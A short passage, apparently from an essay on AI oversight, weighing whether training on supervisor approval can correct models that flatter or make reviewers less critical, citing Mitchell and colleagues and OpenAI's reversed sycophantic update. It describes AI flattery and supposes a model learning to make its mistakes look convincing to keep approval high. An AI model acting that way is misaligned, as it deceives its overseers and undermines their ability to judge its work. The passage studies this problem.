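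The most hopeful objection is that better training will solve the problem. If supervisors dislike output that makes their work harder, they can give it low ratings, and the developer can train on those. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people tend to prefer fluent, confident output even when it makes them less critical, so such output would not reliably get low ratings. They accept feedback from approvals as one part of supervision, provided developers check it against an independent measure of how well people are reviewing.

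OpenAI's experience can support either side. Training on approval made the model worse in a way that the usual tests missed, but users objected within hours and the company reversed the update within days. Users could object because the flattery was obvious. A model that had learned to make its mistakes look convincing would have drawn fewer complaints and had equally good approval figures.
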